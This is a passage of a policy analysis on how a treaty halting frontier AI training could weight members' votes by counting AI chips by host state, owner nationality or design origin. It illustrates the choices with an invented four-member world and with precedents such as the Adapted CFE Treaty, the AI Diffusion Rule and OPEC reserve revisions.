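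Belfield discusses adding secure enclaves or location tracking to chips. If a chip stopped working unless its designer renewed a digital license every few months, the designer's home state could shut those chips down anywhere. That would make its claim to votes far stronger and let it enforce a halt directly. But other states would have good reason to refuse such chips, since the designer's home state could also use the licenses to disable their data centers in an unrelated dispute.

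### If the halt also stops chip production

A halt might ban the production of new AI chips as well as frontier training. At first, this would weaken the origin states, because the United States, for example, could not punish a member by withholding new chips if nobody was allowed to make any. Withholding spare parts would still give origin states some leverage, but less than usual, because idle data centers need fewer repairs.

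The leverage would return as the vote approached, because someone would have to make the first chips after the halt. At their late 2025 rate, the five largest designers would ship as much compute in about 13 months as the whole world had bought by the end of that year. TSMC also makes chips for phones and ordinary computers, so its factories could stay open through the halt and switch back to AI chips fairly quickly. The origin states could then decide which countries received the new chips first. A long halt would increase this power, because the existing chips would be older and further behind the new ones.

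The origin states' leverage would be strongest over states with no chip industry, such as the UAE. China has been replacing Nvidia's chips with its own, and a halt that banned chip production but allowed research into chip design and manufacturing would give China more time to catch up. The origin states would therefore have the least leverage over China, the member whose agreement is most important to the halt.

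The states that design and make chips would have this leverage even if those chips earned them no votes. A government that expected to need Nvidia chips after the halt would already have a reason to vote with the United States. Counting Nvidia chips for the United States would add formal votes to that influence. The states where the chips are located would get no votes for them, even though those states could keep them switched off.

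## Combining the rules, with a worked example

The host state, the home state and the supplier state all have some power over the chips, but each rule alone credits only one of them. A treaty could combine the rules to give all three some credit, but the result depends heavily on how it combines them. Real data are too uncertain to show the differences between methods clearly, so the example below uses an invented world.

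### An invented world with 20 million H100e

The agreement has four members: the United States, China, a Gulf state (G), and a group of other states (E) that always votes as a bloc. Together they have 20 million H100e, about as much as the world had actually bought by the end of 2025.

| Owner | Designer | Location | Compute (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | United States | United States | 12 |
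| American companies | United States | G | 1 |
| American companies | United States | E | 2 |
| Companies from G | United States | G | 1 |
| Companies from E | United States | E | 1.5 |
| Chinese companies | United States | China | 1.5 |
| Chinese companies | China | China | 1 |

G hosts 1 million H100e owned by American companies and 1 million owned by its own companies, so by location it has 2 million, or 10 percent of the total. By the owner's nationality, it has 1 million, or 5 percent. The origin rule here assigns each chip to the state where it was designed.

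| Rule | United States | G | E | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 60% | 10% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Nationality | 75% | 5% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Design origin | 95% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The location and nationality rules give different results only because American companies keep 3 million H100e in G and E. China has the same share under both rules because its companies keep all their chips at home and no foreign company has chips there.

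Suppose lifting the halt takes two-thirds of the votes. The United States can lift it alone if the treaty counts compute by nationality. If the treaty counts by location, the United States has 60 percent and needs a partner. Any of the other three is enough, so G's 10 percent is as useful as E's 17.5 percent. Under that count, the Banzhaf index gives the United States 70 percent of the power and the other three 10 percent each.

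Now suppose the treaty requires 85 percent, as the International Monetary Fund does for its most important decisions. A member can block the decision alone if it has more than 15 percent. The United States can do so under every rule. E can do so only under the location rule, because its share falls from 17.5 to 7.5 percent when the American chips on its territory count for the United States. (If E's states voted separately, they would have to stay together to block anything.)

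China's power also changes, although its share of the votes does not. By location, no coalition reaches 85 percent without both the United States and E, so those two have equal power and China has little. By nationality, the United States and China together have 87.5 percent and can lift the halt even if everyone else objects. China's share of the power on the Banzhaf index is 12.5 percent by location and 30 percent by nationality. It might therefore prefer a nationality rule if the required majority were 85 percent, even though that rule gives its main rival three-quarters of the votes. If the required majority were two-thirds, it would prefer a location rule, because a nationality rule would leave it with no influence.

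Under the design-origin rule, the United States could lift the halt alone with either majority.

### Splitting each chip

The simplest way to combine the rules is to take a weighted average of the three shares:

vote weight = a × location share + b × nationality share + c × origin share

The weights a, b and c cannot be negative and must sum to 1. In effect, the formula divides every chip into three parts and gives one each to the host, home and origin states. With equal weights, a chip in G that one American company designed and another owns counts one-third for G and two-thirds for the United States.

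For the United States, an equal split works out as follows:

(60 + 75 + 95) ÷ 3 = 76.7 percent

The same calculation gives G 5 percent, E 8.3 percent and China 10 percent.

An equal split gives the United States more votes than the nationality rule does, because the United States is both the home state and the origin state for most of the chips and so gets two of the three parts. The result depends on which rules the members include in the average. If they added a fourth rule for where chips are fabricated, and all American-designed chips came from Taiwan, an equal four-way split would give Taiwan 23.75 percent. The American share would fall to 57.5 percent, and the United States would lose its two-thirds majority.

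The equal three-way split also gives the United States and E together exactly 85 percent, so they could lift the halt if the treaty required "at least 85 percent" but not if it required "more than 85 percent". An error in the recorded location or owner of even one American chip in E could change the result.

Members could leave out the origin rule by setting c to zero, since supplier states have influence even without extra votes. They would then have to choose a, the weight on location. In the invented world, the United States falls below two-thirds of the vote if a is above 56 percent, and E can block an 85 percent majority if a is above 75 percent. A split of 80 percent location and 20 percent nationality would give the United States 63 percent, G 9, E 15.5 and China 12.5. An even split would give the United States 67.5 percent, just enough to lift the halt alone under a two-thirds rule.

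No measurement can establish the right value of a. Either the host or the home state can often keep a chip idle alone, so their contributions to keeping it idle can't be neatly divided into shares that would determine a. The members would have to negotiate the weights, and each government could easily work out which ones favored it.

A split makes it harder to gain votes by moving chips or companies. Shifting one percentage point of the votes requires moving 200,000 H100e under a pure location rule but 600,000 under an equal split. Reincorporating a company moves only a third as many votes as it would under a pure nationality rule. But inspectors have to establish the location, owner and designer of every chip, and members can dispute all three.

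### Counting the same chip more than once

Giving every state full credit under every rule, to avoid arguing over weights, would count every chip three times. The United States would get 12 million H100e for location, 15 million for nationality and 19 million for design, or 46 million in all. G would get 3 million, E 5 million and China 6 million. The total would be 60 million H100e, although the world has only 20 million.

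If the members divided these figures by the real total of 20 million, their shares would add up to 300 percent. Dividing by 60 million would produce the equal split again, so giving full credit under every rule amounts to adopting an equal split without anyone having openly agreed to it.

Another version, which causes more trouble, lets each state claim any chip that is on its territory or belongs to one of its companies, but only once per chip. The United States then claims 15 million H100e, G 2 million, E 3.5 million and China 2.5 million. Each claim is accurate, but they add up to 23 million because the 3 million H100e that American companies keep abroad are counted twice, while chips in their owner's home country are counted once.

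States could exploit this by exchanging chips. If companies from E moved 1 million H100e to G, and companies from G moved 1 million to E, each state would host as much compute as before, and its companies would own as much as before. But each state could claim another million, because its companies' chips abroad would count in addition to the foreign-owned chips it hosts. E's share of the votes would rise from 15.2 to 18 percent and G's from 8.7 to 12 percent, while the American share would fall from 65.2 to 60 percent.

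The Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks in Basel, avoids this problem by publishing one set of international banking statistics by location and another by nationality. If the London branch of a Japanese bank lends to a company in Brazil, the "locational" statistics record a loan from Britain, and the "consolidated" statistics record a loan by a Japanese bank. Economists use the first set to study where lending takes place and the second to study which countries' banks would lose money if borrowers defaulted. They do not add the two totals, since that would count the same loan twice.

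The ledgers also differ in how they treat lending within a bank. If the Tokyo head office lends the money to its London branch first, the locational statistics include that internal loan as well as the loan to Brazil, while the consolidated statistics cancel it out. A compute register could similarly count chips twice when one cloud company rents them from another and rents them out again. Both companies may report the same chips as part of their capacity, so the register's operators would need to match the reports before adding them up.

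Inspectors could produce both compute ledgers from one list that records, for each batch of chips, the host state and the home states of the owner and operator. Members could start compiling the list before they agreed on a voting formula, and they could change the formula later without a new inventory. The drawback is that governments would see exactly who gained from each formula before choosing one, as the delegates did in the 1959 election to the Maritime Safety Committee.

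### National and territorial ceilings in the Adapted CFE Treaty

Arms control offers an example of using both counts at once. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited the tanks, armored vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters of two groups of states, in effect NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Group limits made little sense after the Warsaw Pact dissolved and some of its former members joined NATO. In November 1999, thirty states signed an adapted version that set limits for each state instead.

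The Adapted CFE Treaty gave each state a national ceiling for the equipment it owned anywhere in the treaty area. It also set territorial ceilings for the tanks, armored vehicles and artillery in a territory, whoever owned them. An American tank in Germany counted toward the American national ceiling and the German territorial ceiling. The treaty never added the two counts together, so this did not inflate any total. The national ceiling prevented the United States from avoiding its limit by keeping tanks abroad, and the territorial ceiling prevented its allies from stationing far more tanks in one country than that country's neighbors had accepted. Stationing tanks in another country also required the host's consent.

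A halt treaty could apply the same idea by requiring two majorities, one counted by location and one by nationality. Most decisions of the Council of the European Union similarly need the support of 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. In the invented world, if both counts required two-thirds, the United States would have enough votes by nationality but would need a partner to reach two-thirds by location. With an 85 percent requirement, E could block the decision in the location count.

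Requiring two majorities would spare the members from negotiating a and b. It would also make the vote harder to manipulate, because a developer that wanted to end the halt might have to shift votes in both counts, by moving chips and by changing its nationality. However, lifting the halt would be at least as hard as under the stricter of the two counts. That would suit members who fear a premature restart, but not those who fear that one state could prolong the halt for its own advantage.

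The CFE precedent shows that thirty governments could agree on the design, but not that it would have worked. NATO members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, and it never came into force. Russia left the original treaty in 2023. Tanks are also easier to assign to states than chips, since an army usually owns the tanks it operates, while a chip may belong to a company with shareholders in many countries.

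### Agreements between host and home states

The treaty could let each pair of host and home states decide how to divide the chips they both have a claim to, instead of setting one formula for all chips. Most chips would need no agreement because their host and home state are the same. In the invented world, only the 3 million American-owned H100e in G and E have different host and home states, so the United States would need two agreements, one with G and one with E.

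This approach can account for details that a general formula misses. For example, if G had promised not to enter an American data center, the two governments might agree to count the chips there for the United States. If G's government had the right to use part of another site, the two governments could count that part for G.

The treaty would still need a default rule for cases where the two states cannot agree, and the default would shape every negotiation. If it counted chips by location, E would start with all 2 million American-owned H100e on its territory and would have no reason to give any up without getting something in return. The United States would have the same advantage if the default counted chips by the owner's nationality. An even split would give each side something to lose if the talks failed, but both sides might simply accept it instead of negotiating an agreement.

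Agreements between two states can also affect all the others. Under a location default, the United States begins with 60 percent of the votes. If E agreed to count its American-owned chips for the United States, the American share would rise to 70 percent, enough to lift the halt alone under a two-thirds rule. China would lose its influence through an agreement it had no part in. E would lose its power to block an 85 percent majority if it gave up only 500,000 of those 2 million H100e.

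The United States would have a lot to offer in return, including licenses for more advanced chips. A host that wanted to expand its AI industry after the halt might value those licenses more than its votes. The treaty could limit this trade by requiring states to publish their agreements and conclude them before the halt begins, when nobody knows how a future vote will go. It could also let other members reject an agreement that gave one state a majority or a veto it did not have before. That would protect those members, but states would then have to negotiate each bilateral agreement with the whole membership.

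### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the United States designed a mixed system for counting chips, though it used the counts to limit exports rather than allocate votes. The AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups, as Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains. Buyers in the United States and 18 listed allies could generally get unlimited numbers of advanced chips. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. Every other country had a limit, but not all the chips in the country counted toward it.

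| Buyer | Where its chips counted | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer of a small quantity | Nowhere | 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 advanced chips |
| Ordinary buyer outside the allies | Host country's allocation | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027, or about 50,000 chips |
| Approved company from outside the allies | The company's own allocation in each country | 5,064 million TPP by 2027, or about 320,000 chips |
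| Approved American or allied company | The company's worldwide fleet | Percentages of its total compute |

The chip numbers come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By 2027, a single approved company could have held more than six times as much compute in a country as all of that country's ordinary buyers combined. Several approved companies could operate in the same country, each with its own allocation.

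BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains the accounting with an invented "company ABC". Until BIS approves the company, its licensed chips count against the host country's allocation. After approval, the company gets its own allocation, and its chips no longer count against the host's.

In the invented world, G's own companies have 1 million H100e on its territory and American companies have another million there. These numbers far exceed the rule's limits for ordinary buyers, but the accounting would work the same way. If no company had BIS approval, all 2 million would count against G's allocation, as under a location rule. If BIS approved only the American companies, the amount counted against G would fall to 1 million, as under a nationality rule, even though no chips had moved or been sold.

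G would welcome that change under an export limit, because it would leave more room for its own buyers, but would object under a voting rule, because it would lose half its votes. The CFE ceilings worked like the export limit, since a state with fewer tanks counted against its ceiling had more room to add others. States that accept a method for limits may therefore find it much harder to accept for votes.

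According to BIS, an approved American or allied company could keep no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the listed allies, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. An approved American company also had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States. Each company's total included chips owned by its parent companies and subsidiaries, so it could not avoid the limits by moving chips to a subsidiary.

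If the American companies in the invented world were one company with 15 million H100e, under the rule it could keep up to 3.75 million outside the listed allies, with at most 1.05 million in any one non-allied country. Its 1 million in G would be just within that second limit. If none of E's states were listed allies, the company would have to spread its 2 million in E over at least two of those states.

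A halt treaty that counted chips by location could use similar limits to stop a company from giving one host too many votes. A 7 percent limit would cap the American contribution to G at 1.05 million H100e, or 5.25 percent of the world's votes. The United States would probably accept such a limit readily, since most of the chips would have to stay there or with its allies. G might see it as a limit on its economy and its influence.

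Under the rule, BIS also required the chips' owner to apply for approval, and if another company operated the chips, both companies needed approval. This works for permission, since two companies can each hold a license for the same data center, but it does not settle how to count votes if the owner and the operator come from different states.

Agreements between governments could change the limits. A country could double its allocation, to about 100,000 chips, by giving the United States satisfactory security commitments. Companies from outside the allied countries also needed such an agreement between their government and the United States to get their own allocations, and BIS could withdraw their status if either government ended the agreement. The limits were therefore a default that agreements could change, but the United States had chosen the default itself and could refuse any change.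 Negotiators of a halt treaty would need a default that no single member controlled.

BIS planned to track each country's allocation by adding up the chips it licensed, starting when the rule took effect. This total would be a poor basis for votes, though it is easier to get than one from inspecting data centers. A licensed chip might never arrive, and chips already in the country would not count. A state that had bought heavily before 2025 could have had the same total as one with no chips.

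The limits never restricted anyone in practice. Companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, and two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Pillsbury notes that the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations because the Commerce Department had not formally repealed it. BIS did so on November 19, 2026. The repeal removed the country limits and the approval system for data centers, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept an exception for companies that develop, make or store chips.

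The Diffusion Rule is therefore a useful, detailed design for recording the same chips by host and by company, but it provides no evidence of how companies would have responded. American partners and the chip industry objected to it, even though it only limited new purchases. A treaty that used similar accounts to allocate votes would need the consent of the countries whose votes it allocated.

### Leaving disputed chips out

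If states cannot agree on which of them a chip counts toward, they could leave it out of every state's total. Governments did this with emissions from the fuel that ships and aircraft burn on international journeys. A ship might buy fuel in Singapore, fly Panama's flag, belong to a Greek company and carry Chinese goods to Germany. All five countries have some link to its emissions.

In the 1990s, governments at the UN climate talks considered eight ways to allocate emissions from international aviation and shipping, but could not agree on one. The options included counting the emissions for the state that sold the fuel, the operator's home state, the state of registration, or the states where a journey began or ended. Governments report emissions from fuel sold for international transport separately and leave them out of their national totals. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required developed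 countries to limit these emissions through the UN's aviation and shipping organizations instead.

That compromise had some appeal because governments generally wanted fewer emissions in their totals, so no state lost anything by leaving out a ship's fuel. If chips counted toward votes, every state would want the disputed ones in its total, and leaving them out would help some members and hurt others.

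In the invented world, leaving out the 3 million American-owned H100e in G and E reduces the total to 17 million. The United States has 12 million of that, or 70.6 percent, so it can lift the halt alone under a two-thirds rule. G has 5.9 percent, E 8.8 percent and China 14.7 percent. The United States and China together have 85.3 percent, so they could also meet an 85 percent majority without G or E. The two hosts could not block the vote, even though they have 5.5 million H100e on their territory.

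The treaty could instead keep the disputed chips in the total but give nobody the votes for them. The shares would then be 60 percent for the United States, 5 for G, 7.5 for E and 12.5 for China, with 15 percent unassigned. The United States could no longer reach two-thirds alone. But the four members would have exactly 85 percent, so any of them, even G with its 5 percent, could veto a decision that required an 85 percent majority. If members disputed any more chips, no vote could reach 85 percent.

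Either version would encourage states to start disputes. If the treaty removed disputed chips from the total, disputing the chips in G and E would let the United States raise its share from 60 to 70.6 percent under a default rule that counted chips by location, or let E raise its share from 7.5 to 8.8 percent under one that counted them by nationality. If disputed chips stayed in the total, a member that opposed lifting the halt could dispute as many as possible to make the required majority unreachable. The treaty would need a tribunal to reject weak claims and a deadline for making them.

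A halt treaty can cover chips that don't count toward any state's voting weight. The UN's aviation organization adopted an offsetting scheme in 2016 that assigns each airline to a state for reporting and supervision, without adding the airline's international emissions to that state's national total. A halt treaty could likewise make the host state responsible for inspecting a data center while a tribunal decides which state gets the votes. If the halt covered only chips already attributed to a state, a company could escape it by making its chips' nationality hard to determine.

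### Comparing the methods

The table applies the main methods to the same 20 million H100e. The United States can always block an 85 percent majority, so the last column lists only the other members that can do so alone.

| Method | United States | G | E | China | US can lift alone with two-thirds? | Others that can block 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location only | 60% | 10% | 17.5% | 12.5% | No | E |
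| Nationality only | 75% | 5% | 7.5% | 12.5% | Yes | None |
| Equal three-way split | 76.7% | 5% | 8.3% | 10% | Yes | None |
| Half location, half nationality | 67.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | Yes | None |
| 80% location, 20% nationality | 63% | 9% | 15.5% | 12.5% | No | E |
| Majorities by both location and nationality | 60% and 75% | 10% and 5% | 17.5% and 7.5% | 12.5% and 12.5% | No | E |
| Disputed chips removed from total | 70.6% | 5.9% | 8.8% | 14.7% | Yes | None |
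| Disputed chips kept in total | 60% | 5% | 7.5% | 12.5% | No | G, E and China |

A fixed split is the easiest to apply once members have agreed on the weights, and it leaves no chip without a state. Host–home agreements handle unusual sites better, but they encourage states to trade votes for chips. Leaving disputed chips out seems the worst general solution, because it rewards disputes and can change the required majority by accident. It would work better as a temporary measure for a small number of chips.

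Requiring majorities in both ledgers looks like the strongest option for a halt that depends on both host and home states. Each state would keep a say based on the kind of control it has, and members would not need to decide how much one kind counts relative to the other. They would still have to choose the size of the majorities, and governments that expect to lose votes under one ledger would bargain hard over it. Both ledgers would also need reliable records of the same chips, including their owners, operators and locations on the date members choose for the count.

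## Why states would misstate their holdings, and what a declaration must contain

Both ledgers would start from each state's declaration, its formal statement of the chips it claims. A state gains by declaring too many chips if the treaty uses the number to assign votes, whereas under a limit on compute it gains by declaring too few, because chips it leaves out don't use up its allowance.

Under a halt with weighted votes, each chip a state declares adds to its votes but also comes under monitoring, so a government might claim chips it doesn't have and hide some of its real ones.

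### When overstating pays

Overstating pays for a state when:

value of the extra votes > added dues + (probability of detection × penalty)

Dues here are fees that the treaty might charge each member in proportion to the compute it declares.

The temptation to overstate holdings is greatest for a state just short of a voting threshold. In the invented world with 20 million H100e, China has 12.5 percent of the votes by location and can't block a decision that needs 85 percent. If it declared 590,000 H100e that did not exist, its share would rise to just over 15 percent and it would have a veto. G would have to falsely declare about 1.2 million H100e to get the same veto, and the United States would have to falsely declare 4 million to lift the halt alone under a two-thirds rule. These states would gain much less from smaller lies.

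Outside estimates are too rough to expose a lie of that size. Epoch AI's range for smuggled compute in China alone spans about 1.3 million H100e, more than twice the 590,000 China would need.

False claims also reduce honest members' shares by enlarging the total. China's extra 590,000 would cut E's share from 17.5 to 17 percent. If E expected other members to inflate their figures, it would have a reason to inflate its own.

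The penalty has to be more than the loss of the false chips, or a state would risk nothing by trying. Suppose the treaty also cancels the votes for k real chips for every false one that inspectors find. If every vote is worth the same, and dues are negligible, overstating pays on average only when:

probability of detection < 1 ÷ (1 + k)

To remove the incentive, inspectors need to catch at least half of the false claims if k is 1, and at least a fifth if k is 4. A state close to a veto would need a stronger deterrent, because a few extra votes matter so much to it. The penalty would also have to come before the vote. If a false declaration tipped the decision to lift the halt, cancelling votes a year later would not undo the training runs that followed.

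### Chips a government would rather hide

Votes would give governments little reason to declare their military chips. A cluster of 50,000 H100e would earn a government 0.25% of the votes if the world had 20 million H100e. To claim those votes, the government would have to reveal the cluster's size, location and purpose to its rivals, who might use the information to plan an attack. An undeclared cluster could also keep training during the halt, which would give the government a head start.

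The treaty could let states declare military chips in less detail if they gave up the votes those chips would earn. States would then have no reason to exaggerate the number, but the other members would still need some assurance that the chips were not training a frontier model.

Hiding and inventing chips at the same time could be harder to detect than doing either alone. Suppose a state omits 200,000 H100e at a military site and adds 200,000 imaginary ones to a commercial data center. Its total and voting weight are correct, and the total matches its import records, but the halt does not cover the chips that matter most. A declaration therefore has to identify individual chips, even if the vote uses only the total.

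### OPEC's oil reserves

Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, had a similar incentive in the 1980s. They were bargaining over how much oil each could produce, and a country's reserves, the oil it expected to be able to extract, were one argument for a larger quota. Ali Hussain, a former OPEC researcher, lists the largest increases in Oil & Gas Journal's *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* (2005):

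| Member | Year | Increase in reported reserves (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1984 | 26 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1986 | 64 |
| Iran | 1986 | 34 |
| Iraq | 1987 | 28 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 85 |
| Total | | 237 |

Other data series give different dates and sizes for the increases. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991 (billions of barrels)*, which uses American government data, shows Iraq's estimated reserves rising from 47 to 100 billion barrels in 1988 and Saudi Arabia's rising by 88 billion in 1990.

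Scientific American's *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998) counts six OPEC members that raised their figures by 42 to 197 percent, or 287 billion barrels in all, without major discoveries or new technology to justify it. This is the main evidence that the revisions were strategic. Sadad Al-Husseini, a retired vice-president of the Saudi state oil company, called about 300 billion barrels of OPEC's growth speculative "because of the quotas", according to Resilience's *Revisiting "The End of Cheap Oil"*.

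Some of the increase was probably genuine. According to the Scientific American article, the earlier figures came from private companies, which had estimated cautiously before governments took over the fields. A larger reserve figure also did not automatically bring a larger quota. MEES's *New Study Focuses on Implicit Criteria for Quota Allocation* (1988) reports that OPEC's attempts to find a formula had failed because members disagreed over how to weight population, capacity, reserves and past production.

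Retaliation may explain part of the pattern. Oil & Gas Journal's *Better Understanding Urged For Rapidly Depleting Reserves* says Venezuela doubled its reserves in 1988 by including heavy oil it had known about for years, which raised its quota. Other members responded with large unsubstantiated increases, as an Iranian official later confirmed. But according to Hussain's dates, four of the five Gulf increases came before 1988, so Venezuela's revision can't have prompted most of them.

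The UK Energy Research Centre (2009) considers a link with quota bargaining more likely than a simple correction of earlier errors, but concludes that nobody can judge how wrong the official figures are without independent verification. That seems right, and chips would pose the same problem. First declarations would contain many honest mistakes, so a government that raised its figure before a vote could plausibly say it had just found chips its first count missed.

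After the jumps, many of the figures stopped changing. Kuwait reported exactly 96.5 billion barrels every year from 1991 to 2002, though it produced almost 7.8 billion barrels over that period. New finds could have replaced the oil it pumped, but they are unlikely to have matched production exactly every year. A state could likewise keep reporting an old chip count after companies had sold or scrapped some of the hardware, unless the treaty required it to report each removal.

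Reserves were also a poor measure of how much oil a member could pump at the time. The Los Angeles Times article *New Study Says OPEC Oil Production Capacity Declined 36% Since 1979* describes research for the US Department of Energy that found OPEC's ability to pump oil had shrunk while its reported reserves grew. Planned data centers, like reserves, are a poor measure of what a state can use now, while installed chips are closer to pumping capacity.

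OPEC+, which adds Russia and other producers to OPEC, has recently tried to base its quotas on capacity instead. Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) reports that outside consultants would assess most members' maximum sustainable capacity, which is the output a country can reach within 90 days and sustain for a year. The Saudi energy minister said the process would reward members that invest in production. Similarly, a compute count updated during the halt would reward buying chips.

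The first results have caused a dispute. Iraq claims a capacity of 5.2 million barrels a day, but the consultants put it at 5 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (2026). *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) gives the assessment as 4.9 million and reports that Kazakhstan also considers its own figure too low. OPEC+ put off using the results at its November 29 meeting, and Iraq has warned that it may leave if its quota does not rise. Outside assessment appears to have narrowed the disagreement to about 6 percent of Iraq's capacity, compared with the doubling of its reserves in the American series, but the remaining gap was still enough to delay the whole group.

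### Designs that charge for votes

Some organizations make exaggeration expensive by tying votes to payments. At the International Monetary Fund, a member's quota determines how much money it pays in (its subscription) and most of its votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) lists four inputs to the formula that guides quotas: the size of a member's economy, its openness, the variability of its receipts, and its reserves. If a government gained votes by exaggerating the size of its economy, it would also have to pay a larger subscription.

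The subscription that IMF members pay deters overstatement less than it appears to. A member pays most of it in its own currency, keeps a claim on the Fund and can borrow more if its quota is larger, so governments generally want larger quotas. A better protection is that the quota formula does not change quotas automatically. Any change needs 85 percent of the votes, and the United States has enough to block it.

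Intelsat ran a global satellite communications system from 1964. Under its permanent rules, in force from 1973, a member's share of the system's traffic determined its required investment and its votes on the board. Intelsat calculated that share from its own charges to members, so a member could inflate it only by paying for more satellite capacity and then contributing more capital. The rules also capped the American vote at 40 percent.

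Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this design to AI. It proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" that would build AI able to do nearly all economically useful work, with founding members investing in proportion to their equity. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Votes would depend on money the project had received, so nobody would have to count each country's AI chips.

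These designs work because the institution can measure the relevant quantity itself. The Fund can count the money it receives, and Intelsat could count traffic on its own satellites. In a halt, the treaty body could not count chips this way, because they would stay with companies and governments and it would operate none of them. It could charge for declared chips, but payment would not prove that the chips existed. Counting use would not work either, since the halt is meant to stop the use that matters.

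Dues would also be far too low to deter a determined government from overstating its compute. Suppose the treaty body costs $1 billion a year and charges members by declared compute. If members declare 20 million H100e in total, the dues on each would be $50 a year. A government could then gain about one percentage point of the votes by declaring 200,000 H100e it doesn't have, which would add $10 million a year to its dues. Buying that many real chips and building a data center for them would cost about $6 billion.

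Dues high enough to discourage states from claiming chips they don't have would also push honest members toward hiding real ones. At $5,000 per H100e per year, a state with a million H100e would owe $5 billion a year and could save money by leaving some out. Undeclared chips are more dangerous to a halt than imaginary ones. It therefore seems better to keep dues low and rely on penalties that apply only to false declarations, even though those penalties work only if inspectors find the falsehoods.

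### The TRG Datacenters ranking

A count can be inflated without anyone lying. Voronoi's ranking gave the UAE 23 million H100e, a figure that also appears in TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, which ranked countries by "total AI computer power". The National's *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (2025) repeated the ranking as a measure of present standing. TRG's ten countries add up to about 79 million H100e, but Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world was still just over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

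The ranking's own chip counts show that something is wrong:

| Country | Compute (H100e) | AI chips | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 23.1 million | 188,000 | 123 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 54,000 | 133 |
| France | 2.4 million | 989,000 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 million | 493,000 | 2.4 |
| China | 400,000 | 629,000 | 0.6 |

Nvidia's leading chips each equal about 2.5 H100e, so 188,000 of them would give the UAE less than half a million H100e. The other 22 million or more must come from sites missing from the chip count.

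TRG took its data from Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters (groups of AI chips on one campus). Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) explains that the list includes planned clusters. If Epoch AI knew a site's power capacity but not its chips, it sometimes estimated its computing performance from that capacity. For sites several years away, it assumed that chips would keep getting 26 percent more efficient each year. A planned site could therefore have a very large H100e figure and no chip count, which would explain the Gulf figures.

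Nearly all of the 79 million H100e must have been planned compute or duplicates. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* estimates that the list covered only 10 to 20 percent of existing compute in March 2025. Even 20 percent of the 15 million H100e that existed by January 2026 would be only 3 million.

The Abu Dhabi campus probably accounts for most of the UAE's total. TRG counts 6.4 gigawatts across eight clusters in the country, and the campus has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The National (2025) reported that the finished campus could hold about 2.5 million chips, 13 times TRG's chip count for the whole country.

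Some of the planned compute may also be counted twice. Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the campus, and separate entries for the two would make up 6 of the 6.4 gigawatts. TRG analyzed 746 clusters, while Epoch AI describes its database as having "over 500". Epoch AI offers a separate raw file but advises against using it, because it includes rumors and possible duplicates. The difference suggests that TRG used the raw file, though the totals alone can't prove it. Epoch AI also creates a new entry when a cluster grows by more than 20 percent, so adding up all the entries would count the old chips again.

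By contrast, the data undercounted China's chips. The list covered only about 2 percent of the Nvidia chips designed for sale there, and Epoch AI rounded the Chinese entries and removed their names. TRG ranked China seventh, with half a percent of its total. From the same dataset, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* ranked China second, with 15 percent. Epoch AI had recorded whether each cluster was planned or operating, so the dataset already contained the information needed for a better ranking.

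### What a declaration must state

To serve both ledgers, a declaration would have to record these facts about each chip:

| Entry | Use in the count |
|---|---|
| Chip model | Converts the chip to H100e and identifies its designer |
| Serial number | Shows whether anyone has declared the same chip twice |
| Site | Identifies the host state and tells inspectors where to look |
| Owner, with its parent company | Gives the home state if the treaty counts by owner |
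| Operator, with its parent company | Gives the home state if the treaty counts by operator |
| User | Shows who could start training on the chip |
| Lease term, with any options to renew or buy | Shows whether a tenant should count as the owner |
| Status, with the date it last changed | Separates working chips from stored or future ones |

A declaration must list each chip as installed, stored, ordered or announced. An installed chip is in a server with power and can run. A stored chip exists but is not connected. An ordered chip is under contract, and an announced chip is only part of a plan. Most ordered chips and all announced chips have no serial number yet, because nobody has made them. Requiring a serial number for every vote would have excluded most of TRG's total for the UAE.

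The rules for stored chips need more care. If only installed chips earned votes, a state would lose votes when its companies unplugged their hardware, which is what the other members would want them to do during a halt. The treaty could let a chip keep its votes if it was installed when the halt began and then moved to a declared warehouse. Chips that had never been installed would earn no votes, but states would still have to declare them so that the halt covered them.

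Cloud customers change often, so for a chip on short rentals the declaration could name the operator and leave the user blank. For a long lease, it should name the tenant and give the dates. Upgrades also need a record of which chips were removed and where they went, or the old hardware would stay in the count.

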